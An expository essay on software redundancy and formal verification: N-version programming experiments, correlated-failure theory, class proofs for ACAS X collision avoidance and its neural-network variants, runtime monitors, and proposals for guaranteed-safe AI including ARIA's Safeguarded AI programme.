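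Proponents of the method hoped to multiply failure probabilities, as Wimsatt did for independent arguments. If each of two versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are unrelated, both fail on one in a million. Some engineers concluded that each version would need less testing. Others proposed testing two versions against each other and accepting any output on which they agreed. The investigators in two early experiments did this, so they would have counted a mistake common to both versions as a correct answer.

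### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such failures are unrelated. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, such as whether some of the echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius, and works out whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, with a different set for each student.

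They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. For each input a version had to produce 241 true-or-false results, and it failed if any result differed from that of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests in an earlier project.

Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, when we would expect only about 127 such inputs if the versions had failed independently.

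| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the failures had been independent, the count would have varied around 127 with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above 127, and Knight and Leveson's threshold for rejecting independence was 2.33 standard deviations.

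The excess is even larger for pairs. By the published counts, two versions picked at random failed together on an average of about 13 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 0.4 if their failures were independent. One version written in Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version written in Irvine, California, failed on all of them. The Irvine version failed on only 936 of the million inputs, so by chance the two would probably have had no failures in common.

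The shared faults were subtle. One condition required the program to check whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one programmer calculated the angle at one of the points and checked whether it was zero, forgetting that the points are also in line when the angle is 180 degrees. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of these faults.

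Voting still reduced failures from 700 inputs in a million for a single version to about 40 for three versions voting together. If the versions had failed independently, the three would have failed on only about one. No more than eight versions failed on any one input, so a vote among all 27 would have given the right answer every time.

### The critics and the reply

Knight and Leveson concluded only that the assumption of independence was false for their problem, and that engineers should not rely on it in systems where lives are at stake until there was more evidence. Several proponents of N-version programming objected, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

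The critics called the students' programming casual, the 200 acceptance tests inadequate and the problem too small to allow much variety. In contrast, they reported only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance in their own experiment, in which teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages.

Knight and Leveson replied that the students had done their own testing before the 200 cases, and that no published UCLA failure rate was better than theirs. They also pointed out that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. This had happened in their own versions, sometimes with faults in apparently unrelated parts of the programs, as Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) describe in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. The UCLA papers reported no test of whether failures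 coincided more often than chance allows. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so the six versions shared much of their design.

One of Joseph's objections deserves more weight. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only when versions agree on the same wrong answer, since otherwise the voter can detect the error. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on whether the application can safely go without an answer, since a train can wait at a red light but a pilot may need the answer at once.

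The best evidence on the main question came from a larger project led by NASA, for which programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions from one specification. Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team, and so was Knight. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the team also found that failures were not independent. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, published the study. The reply compares the rates at which versions failed in these experiments and in an earlier one of Kelly's:

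| Experiment | Versions | Inputs | One version fails | Three versions voting fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
| NASA and four universities | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| Kelly | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Kelly may have chosen his 100 inputs because they were difficult, so his rates are not comparable with the others. In the two large experiments, voting cut the failure rate by a factor of roughly 20 or 30, which is a real gain, but aviation needs far more. American regulators require that a critical system on an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at that level of reliability.

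### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The students at one university had no contact with those at the other, yet their programs failed together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this can happen without any contact between programmers or any common mistake. They imagined a large population of programmers who could write the program, and let *θ*(*x*) be the proportion whose version would fail on input *x*. Many programmers would get an input with a high *θ* wrong.

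Suppose each version fails with probability 0.1 on a hard 1 percent of inputs and never fails on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. But both can fail only on the hard inputs, where they fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Their joint failure rate is therefore 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate under independence.

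On any given input, the two versions in this example fail independently. Their failures are correlated only across inputs, because one version's failure shows that the input is hard. The chance that the other version fails on it is then 0.1 instead of 0.001. In the earlier calculation about contaminated samples, by contrast, a single error affected every source.

In general, if *p* is the average of *θ* over all inputs:

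probability that both fail = average of *θ*² = *p*² + variance of *θ*

The variance is positive unless all inputs are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. When it is positive, versions drawn from one population fail together more often than independence predicts, averaged over possible pairs of programmers. A particular pair may still never fail together.

Adding versions in the same example gives these failure rates for a majority vote, per million inputs:

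| Versions voting | If failures were independent | With 1 percent of inputs hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 280 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 86 |
| 7 | 0.00004 | 27 |

Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60 percent of programmers would get some input wrong, a single version fails on it with probability 0.6, but a majority vote of three versions fails with probability 0.65. With a very large number of versions, the majority would almost certainly be wrong.

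Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of *θ*, so they tried invented distributions. In one of them, with an average failure rate of two in 10,000, it took 17 versions to bring the rate below one in a billion. Five would have been enough if the versions had failed independently.

### Making the methods differ

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if engineers deliberately have the versions developed by different methods, so that each method has its own hard inputs. For methods A and B the formula becomes:

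probability that both fail = *p*A × *p*B + covariance of *θ*A and *θ*B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard for method A and 1 percent are hard for method B, with the same 0.1 chance of failure on a hard input as before. If these are the same inputs, the versions fail together on one input in 10,000. If only a tenth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the rate is one in 100,000. If none are, the two versions never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion for redundant systems more generally in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

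It is hard to know which differences in method will make programs fail on different inputs. Using a second programming language would not have helped programmers who overlooked that a straight line makes an angle of 180 degrees. Kelly and Avizienis had used specifications in three different languages, but Knight and Leveson noted that the same person wrote all three. For systems in which two of three versions must be right, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for how best to divide the methods among the versions that does not depend on conditions nobody can check.

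Later testing can also undo some of the variety. If testers try the same inputs on every version, each version becomes more reliable, but the remaining faults are more likely to affect the same untested inputs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off.

These questions have become practical again because language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and computer code, can write programs cheaply. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to experiment with many programs written to one specification, which used to be too expensive outside safety-critical work. A hundred versions from one language model are a hundred draws from one population, so Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to them directly. Using several companies' models is closer to using different methods, but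 it helps only if different inputs are hard for different models, and the same inputs may well be hard for models trained on much the same public code.

Better programmers alone, human or otherwise, would not solve this. If they eliminated half of the hard inputs in the example, each version would fail on one input in 2,000 and a pair on one in 20,000. Independence would now predict one in 4 million, which is too low by a factor of 200 instead of 100. Anyone who wants to rely on a vote among such programs therefore has to count their joint failures on inputs with known answers, as Knight and Leveson did.

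### Two lines of evidence for one safety claim

Safety engineers apply the same idea to arguments. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied two lines of evidence for the claim that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it has to act. The first is a long series of tests without a failure, which depends on an oracle, meaning whatever testers use to judge whether an output is correct. The second is a formal verification that the program meets its specification, which depends on the specification being right.

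In one of their examples, either line alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 about the claim. Multiplying the two doubts would give 0.014, but the correct figure for both lines together is 0.045. Even this figure is favourable, because of how the example pairs the possible errors. The expert in it gives the specification a 35 percent chance of being wrong and the oracle a 50 percent chance, but only a 10 percent chance that both are. Littlewood and Wright describe the covariance between the two as positive, whereas their numbers make it negative. Putting other values into their formula shows how much this matters:

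| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt after tests alone | Doubt after verification alone | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (their example) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| 17.5 percent (unrelated errors) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 25 percent | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The last row is the more realistic one if the testers worked out the correct outputs from the same specification.

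A second line of evidence can also add almost nothing. In another of their examples, verification alone gives a confidence of 0.67018, and 19,921 tests without a failure raise it only to 0.67025.

In a third example, an expert who has seen the test results becomes less confident on learning that the verification succeeded. The expert starts with a confidence of 0.80 in the claim. Verification alone would raise it to 0.966, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 0.9996, but both together raise it only to 0.967.

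The reason is that the successful verification was surprising. This expert thinks that only about 1 percent of programs written to a correct specification are perfect, and that verification against a correct specification almost never passes an imperfect one. Verification would therefore succeed less than 1 percent of the time if the specification were correct. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that any program passes against a wrong specification. Success is then over 100 times as likely if the specification is wrong, so the expert's probability that it is wrong rises from 0.04 percent to 3.7 percent. The expert also believes that if the specification is wrong, the oracle almost certainly is too, which removes most of the value of the tests.

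Littlewood and Wright admit that real experts may not hold such beliefs, and some of the numbers are extreme. The example also depends heavily on the assumption that a wrong specification lets everything through. It still shows that further favourable evidence can weaken a case. By contrast, if either of two devices can shut down a reactor, adding the second as a backup cannot make a successful shutdown less likely.

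### Programs and scientific models compared

Versions of a program share a specification much as models share a core. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that all 27 versions and the program they used for checking might contain the same undetected fault. In that case, they would have counted the resulting wrong answers as correct, just as agreement among models cannot reveal the effect of an idealization they all contain.

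Eckhardt and Lee's work suggests that models may go wrong together even if modellers do not copy one another and share no false assumption, because some things are hard for everyone to represent. Clouds are a plausible example, since climate modellers simplify them in conflicting ways and still make similar errors. Adding more modelling groups would not remove this problem. Knight and Leveson recommended that software engineers imitate hardware designers, who look for ways several components could fail together and change the design to prevent them. An ecologist deciding which auxiliary assumption to vary next can follow the same advice.

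The comparison with scientific models fails in one respect, because a program can be completely correct, and six of the 27 may have been. On every input, at least 19 versions were right, so whenever all 27 agreed, their answer was correct. Orzack and Sober accepted that agreement proves a result in this case, where at least one program or model is correct. An ecologist with 27 models of an orchard cannot count on even one of them being correct.

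Estimating failure rates also requires many questions with known answers. Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution and that somebody can tell whether each output is right. Weather models come close to meeting these conditions, because forecasters can check a prediction for tomorrow within a day and do this thousands of times. A projection of the climate in 2100 is a single input, and nobody can check the result yet.

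## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving a property for a whole class of models

Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million inputs, but a test covers only the inputs tried. Engineers can sometimes do better with a class proof, which shows that a property holds in every model meeting a stated description, including models that nobody has examined.

### Four structures that pass

Suppose a machine shakes a structure with a force of 10. A structure of stiffness *k* moves by 10/|*k* − 100|, and any movement above 1 is unsafe. An engineer who tries stiffnesses of 50, 80, 120 and 150 finds movements of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. All four are well below 1, and they include both soft and stiff structures. But every structure with a stiffness between 90 and 110 is unsafe. At 95 the movement is 2, at 99 it is 10, and it grows without limit as the stiffness approaches 100. The cause is resonance,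 in which the structure's natural rhythm matches the machine's, so each push adds to the last.

Drawing the stiffnesses at random from the range 50 to 150 would not help much. Each draw has an 80 percent chance of missing the unsafe structures, so four draws all miss them with probability 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. Twenty draws would all miss them about 1 percent of the time.

A long run of passing samples supports a conclusion about the class. Suppose an engineer draws 459 structures at random and they all pass. If 1 percent or more of the class were unsafe, the chance of such a run would be at most 0.99^459, which is just under 1 percent. The engineer can therefore be 99 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the class is unsafe. Stronger claims need proportionally more draws. At the same confidence, showing that less than one structure in 1,000 is unsafe takes 4,603 draws, and showing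 that less than one in a billion is unsafe takes about 4.6 billion.

The conclusion applies only to structures drawn in the same way. If the force were 0.25 instead of 10, only stiffnesses between 99.75 and 100.25 would fail. That is 0.5 percent of the range from 50 to 150, so the claim that less than 1 percent fails would be true. But if a manufacturer's structures had stiffnesses spread evenly between 99 and 101, a quarter of them would be unsafe.

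With the original force of 10, a line of algebra covers every stiffness, including those not sampled. The movement is at most 1 exactly when |*k* − 100| is at least 10, so every structure with a stiffness of 90 or less, or 110 or more, is safe. The algebra also shows that structures with a stiffness between 90 and 110 fail, which a set of passing samples cannot show.

### The ACAS X tables

In the 1970s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to develop a system that warns pilots of aircraft on a collision course. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) studied that system's planned successor, ACAS X, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot an instruction called an advisory. Advisories concern only climbing and descending. They range from "do not climb" to "climb at 2,500 feet per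 minute or more", and "clear of conflict" means the pilot need do nothing.

ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These distances define a flat cylinder around the pilot's aircraft, shaped like a hockey puck, that no other aircraft should enter.

ACAS X's designers worked out most of its advice beforehand. They wrote a simplified probabilistic model of an encounter and divided the possible heights, distances and speeds into a grid. They gave a near collision a large penalty and each advisory a small one, because pilots dislike needless alarms. A computer then calculated the expected score of each action at each grid point. In flight, the system looks up the scores for the grid points around the current situation, interpolates between them and chooses the best action, using some extra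 rules.

The resulting tables store scores for about 648 billion states. The scores are the best available for the designers' model and penalties, but they do not guarantee that a pilot who follows the advice will avoid the intruder.

### Safe regions for any speed and acceleration

Jeannin and colleagues wrote a separate model in which aircraft move continuously and there are no probabilities. The tables were too large to analyse directly with their methods, so they asked which positions and speeds each advisory is safe from, however the pilot follows it.

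For an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), the designers assume that the pilot accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then climbs at least that fast. The lowest path that obeys the advisory is a curve followed by a straight line, and all other paths that obey it lie above this one. If the intruder always stays below or beside the puck on the lowest path, it cannot enter the puck on any of the infinitely many others.

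An aircraft that starts level and accelerates at rate *a* to a climb rate *v* has, from then on, gained this much height after *t* seconds:

height = *vt* − *v*²/(2*a*)

With *v* at 25 feet per second and *a* at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. If the intruder approaches head-on at the same height and the two aircraft close at 800 feet per second, the advisory is safe from any distance greater than about 5,000 feet.

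Pilots need time to react, so another theorem allows for a delay during which the pilot may accelerate up or down, within a limit. If the pilot stays level during a five-second delay, the safe distance in the example grows to about 9,000 feet. But the theorem must also cover a pilot who accelerates downward at 0.5 g for those five seconds, which raises the safe distance to about 36,000 feet, or nearly seven miles.

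These numbers are examples. In the theorems, the size of the puck, the closing speed, the accelerations and the delay are all symbols, and the results hold for any sensible values. If the FAA revised the assumed acceleration, the proofs would still apply. KeYmaera X, a program for verifying systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, checked the proofs.

The proof covers encounters of any length because an aircraft that starts in the safe region and obeys the advisory stays in it. It also covers encounters that are not head-on. As long as both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, the intruder moves in a straight line relative to the pilot's aircraft. If that line passes 400 feet to one side, the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a puck whose radius is √(500² − 400²), or 300 feet.

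Jeannin and colleagues also converted each region's description from a statement about all future moments into a list of inequalities that a computer can check quickly, and proved the two versions equivalent. Researchers still use this work to try out new proof methods, as in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026).

### Comparing the regions with the tables

ACAS X designers found the first safe regions too strict. The system often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the danger grows, so an advisory can be acceptable even if following it forever would be unsafe. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also proved regions for "safeable" advisories, meaning those that are safe or that a later advisory can still make safe.

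They then checked the tables' advice against both kinds of region, which took a computer cluster about eight days. They counted a state as a counterexample if the advice failed the test and another available advisory would have passed. The ranges below come from 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration.

| Test | Counterexamples | States where no advisory passes |
|---|---|---|
| The advisory must be safe by itself | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 10.4 to 13.5 billion |
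| A later advisory may correct it | 32 to 899 million | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

The first test covered only states in which the previous advice was "clear of conflict". Many of the first row's counterexamples served as test encounters for the full system, which resolved many, though not necessarily all, by issuing later advisories. The second row's counterexamples are more worrying because the system may be unable to recover from those states.

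In one counterexample to the first test, the pilot is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute and the intruder, 600 feet higher, is descending at 1,500. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 200 feet per second, so they meet in 20 seconds. If both aircraft hold their vertical speeds, the climbing one will be 560 feet above the other when they meet. But the tables advise the pilot not to climb. A pilot who levels off at once, and receives no further advisory, will be only about 30 feet below the intruder when they meet. The ACAS X team had already found this behaviour in simulations and was correcting it.

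In one counterexample to the second test, the pilot is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 300 feet above is descending at 3,000. The tables advise the pilot to keep descending. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond to this advisory and two seconds to respond to the next, even the strongest follow-up advisory, to descend at 2,500 feet per minute, cannot keep the aircraft clear of the intruder. An immediate advisory to climb would have avoided the problem.

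Jeannin and colleagues proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety but not that they are necessary, so a counterexample (an advisory that fails the conditions) may still be harmless.

Passing the test does not guarantee safe advice either, because Jeannin and colleagues checked the advice only at the grid points, and ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. Unsafe advice could lie between two safe grid points, just as a stiffness of 100 lies between 80 and 120. They therefore called the comparison a thorough test, not a verification. Their proof for the whole class of models covers the safe regions, but they checked the tables only on a very large sample of points.

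### Neural networks in place of the tables

The tables take up a lot of memory, so researchers have trained neural networks to imitate them. In early checks, researchers tested whether the networks always gave sensible advice for certain ranges of inputs. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) calls such properties "only sanity checks", because they leave out how the aircraft move after the advice.

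Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, accounted for the aircraft's motion by reusing the safe regions. From the earlier proof they derived a condition that every new advisory must meet, and then checked whether a network meets it for all inputs in a range. The inputs to the networks they studied divide into a finite number of regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input. An algorithm can therefore check a whole region at once. If the network always meets the condition, the theorem of Jeannin and colleagues also applies to it, for encounters of any length.

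The tests used research networks with six layers of 45 neurons, which are only loosely modelled on ACAS X. The intruder flew level, and the tests left out "clear of conflict" advice. Of eight cases, sorted by the previous advisory, two were safe and six were unsafe. Each unsafe case had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of failing inputs. In one failure, the network's advice switched from climb to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

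The two safe cases were when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend too, a partial search found failures in these cases as well. The proofs for level intruders were correct but did not extend to this wider class.

Results for a related system for drones also depended on what the researchers assumed. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports failures in the original network and proves a version with rounded inputs safe, but only under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own velocity.

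*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead calculates the probability of a near collision, assuming that the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upward at an eighth of gravity, downward at the same rate, or not at all. This probability applies only to intruders that behave this way, much as the results from the 459 draws apply only to structures drawn in the same way.

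### What every model in the class assumes

Jeannin and colleagues varied a great deal at once, but their models still share several idealizations:

| | What the proofs allow to vary | What every model assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Delay, acceleration, exact path | The pilot obeys within the delay and accelerates at least at the minimum rate |
| Geometry | Size of the puck, heights, speeds, angle of approach | There is one intruder, and it flies straight at a constant speed and climb rate |
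| Sensing | Nothing | The system knows all positions and speeds exactly |

Real encounters can break any of these assumptions. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the older warning system and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. A proof for models in which pilots follow the advisory does not apply when a pilot follows the controller instead.

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) removed the assumption that the intruder does not manoeuvre. They treated an encounter as a game between two players who decide independently. In one of their models, the intruder can change its vertical acceleration, up to a limit *c*, any number of times.

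If the intruder accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity, a pilot who does the same gains no height on it. The pilot's winning strategy is to add *c* to the minimum acceleration, which gives half of gravity in this case. The theorem therefore assumes that the aircraft's maximum acceleration is at least the minimum plus *c*. If the maximum is half of gravity, the theorem covers only intruders that accelerate at up to a quarter of gravity. Some limit is unavoidable, because no pilot can guarantee an escape from a much more agile aircraft.

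The wider class also has a weaker guarantee. Jeannin and colleagues proved that every way of obeying a safe advisory avoids the intruder, while Cleaveland and colleagues proved only that the pilot has some way of avoiding it. A pilot who obeys the advisory with the minimum acceleration may still come too close.

### What a class proof settles

When several models agree, an unexamined model might still disagree, or the agreement might depend on some detail of the models we chose. A class proof rules out both possibilities for the class. It covers every encounter between straight-flying aircraft, and the result cannot depend on the pilot accelerating at exactly a quarter of gravity, because it holds for every positive value. Räz's theorem does the same for predators that ignore one another. Levins had argued that a result is secure if the alternatives cover every possibility, and a proof about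 an arbitrary positive number meets that condition for all positive numbers.

The proof does not show whether a real system belongs to the class. In the example of the shaken structure, the number 100 is the structure's mass multiplied by the square of the shaking rate. If the machine runs 10 percent faster, the 100 becomes 121. A structure with a stiffness of 120, which was safe with a movement of 0.5, now moves by 10. The algebra was correct and covered every stiffness, but it assumed a fixed shaking rate.

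Further proofs about the same class would not reveal this, and neither would a second program that checked the first proof. Somebody has to measure how fast the machine runs or, for ACAS X, how quickly pilots respond and how often intruders manoeuvre. If the assumptions hold in 99 encounters out of 100, the proof rules out a near collision in those 99, provided the advisories are safe, but gives no information about the other one.

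### Checking the assumptions during operation

A system can also check, while it is running, whether its surroundings still match the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such checks, called monitors, from the verified model and proves them correct. Mitsch and Platzer note that if the real system does not fit the model, the proof does not apply to it.

Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose it holds 100 litres, contains 99.5, and has a controller that adjusts the flow at least once a second. In the verified model, the controller may let in at most the remaining space divided by the time until the next adjustment, here 0.5 litres per second. Mitsch and Platzer describe three monitors:

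- The controller monitor checks each decision before it takes effect. If the controller asks for 0.8 litres per second, the monitor rejects this and substitutes an action already proved safe, such as closing the inlet.
- The model monitor compares successive measurements. If the tank held 90 litres and took in 0.5 litres per second, it should contain 90.5 a second later. A reading of 90.9 suggests that water is entering from a source the model leaves out.
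- The prediction monitor allows for disturbances of a limited size. If unknown sources can add up to 0.2 litres per second, an inflow of 0.5 could raise 99.5 litres to 100.2. The monitor therefore permits only 0.3.

It would be too late to act if the monitor checked only whether the tank had overflowed, though that check would be simpler. The model monitor can also react too late, so Mitsch and Platzer added the prediction monitor. Its guarantee also assumes that the disturbance stays within the stated limit. They point out that no guarantee is possible without some limit on how far reality can depart from the model.

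Monitors also depend on the sensors. Suppose the gauge always reads 5 litres low. At 99.5 litres it shows 94.5, a level at which the controller may let in a full litre per second. If it does, the tank overflows within a second. The readings rise by the amount the model predicts, so no monitor detects the error. A second gauge of a different type could expose it.

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the approach from models to working programs, which they ran on ordinary robot hardware. They generated the program and its monitors from the verified model with proofs at each step, so the program's safety depends on whether the model describes the physical surroundings correctly, which the monitors check as the robot moves. Teuber and colleagues used the same kind of conditions as the controller monitor, but checked the network against them for all inputs before any flight.

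For aircraft, a monitor could compare each new position of the intruder with the straight line that the model predicts. But aircraft have less time and fewer safe fallbacks than a water tank. If an intruder 3,000 feet away starts to climb while the two aircraft close at 800 feet per second, the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet in about three seconds. The ACAS X designers allow pilots three seconds to respond to a strengthened advisory. The system would have to act earlier, in case the intruder climbs, and would therefore issue more alarms. An aircraft also cannot stop in mid-air, and in more than 10 billion of the tables' states no advisory passed either test.

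Monitors are also useful after the flight because they record how often the assumptions fail. Mitsch and Platzer say that frequent violations mean the model needs revising. If the monitors reported no violations in 459 randomly chosen encounters, the operators could be 99 percent confident that the assumptions fail in less than 1 percent of such encounters. This holds only if the monitors detect every violation, and the faulty gauge shows that they may miss some.

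## Safety guarantees for AI proved in several world models

ACAS X does one job, and its verifiers could describe the setting in a few equations, with two aircraft, a pilot who obeys its advisories, and an intruder who flies straight. An AI system that writes software, advises patients or moves around a hospital meets many more kinds of situation. Some researchers still want to prove such systems safe. Because nobody can be sure which formal description of the world is right, their proposals allow for several at once.

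### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and the safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

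In a hypothetical example, a robot carries supplies along hospital corridors at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. The specification is that it never touches a person while it is moving. In the world model, people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second and the robot detects everyone nearby instantly. The robot takes one second and half a metre to stop, and a person can walk at most 1.5 metres in that time. If the robot brakes whenever somebody comes within 2.5 metres, a verifier can prove that it meets the specification with half a metre to spare.

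Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide. At level 0 there is no explicit model. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 2, a machine-learning system generates causal models, and people test the system by checking whether it gives serious weight to their own scientific models. At level 3, human experts audit the whole model, and at level 4 a proof connects it to the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. That would be a class proof over the widest possible class, and few useful properties could have one. The robot's property has no such proof, because in some possible worlds people move too fast for any robot to avoid.

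The definition allows a single world model, a set of them, or a probability distribution over them. Human behaviour is the main reason for using sets. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build an accurate, interpretable model of people, so they suggest listing a class of possible behaviours and having the verifier check the system against each one. The hospital model does this on a small scale by allowing every walking speed up to 1.5 metres per second.

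### Can anyone build the world model?

Critics have concentrated on the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who likes formal verification, argues that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson 2024) uses Mars landings to show that a proof about software does not guarantee a result in the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the Perseverance lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. Eliminating that fifth would still leave about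 40 percent of missions failing.

Both critics also single out the idea of DNA synthesizers that prove their products safe. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the actual proposal was much narrower, but Dalrymple and colleagues propose two things. The first is a synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens, which needs hardly any world model if the machine only has to compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences. The second is a bound on the risk from any sequence at all. This would require a world model that relates molecular structure to disease, and Dickson is right that biologists are very far from having one.

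Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complicated to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This last argument is insufficient because it implies only that the AI system can predict the world well, and people also need a model that they can read, check and prove things about.

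An inaccurate model can still be useful if it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it permits everything the real system can do, even if it also permits things that never happen. A hospital model in which people move at up to 13 metres per second, faster than any sprinter, is sound with respect to speed. But the robot would have to stop whenever anybody was within 13.5 metres, so it would hardly move in a busy hospital.

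A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the position paper's authors, asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If the model lets a person react to a message in any way, no message is provably harmless. Any tighter limit requires evidence about how people can react, which nobody has for every person and every message.

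Monitoring a system is useful even if we believe we have a guarantee, though another commenter on the same reply thought it would be pointless. The guarantee is relative to the world model, and a runtime monitor checks whether that model still fits.

### What became of the proposal

David Dalrymple put these ideas into a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a publicly funded British body. ARIA's page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, lists a budget of £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in industries where safety matters. The organisers hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

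In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that the programme had dropped its plan for a dedicated team to develop machine-learning capabilities, because it expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of them soon. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that £18 million moved from that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. International agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

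ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove widely used software and hardware secure. It reviews proposals for further projects every quarter, and the current round closes on 31 October 2026. Dalrymple, whom Ammann has succeeded as director, had become less hopeful about assurance. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that Dalrymple told *The Guardian* in January 2026 that the science needed to establish that advanced AI is reliable would probably not arrive in time. Dalrymple said the next best thing was to control and mitigate the harm.

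Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because a program is already a formal object and needs less modelling than a patient or a city. Ammann cites as a precedent an American military research programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter.

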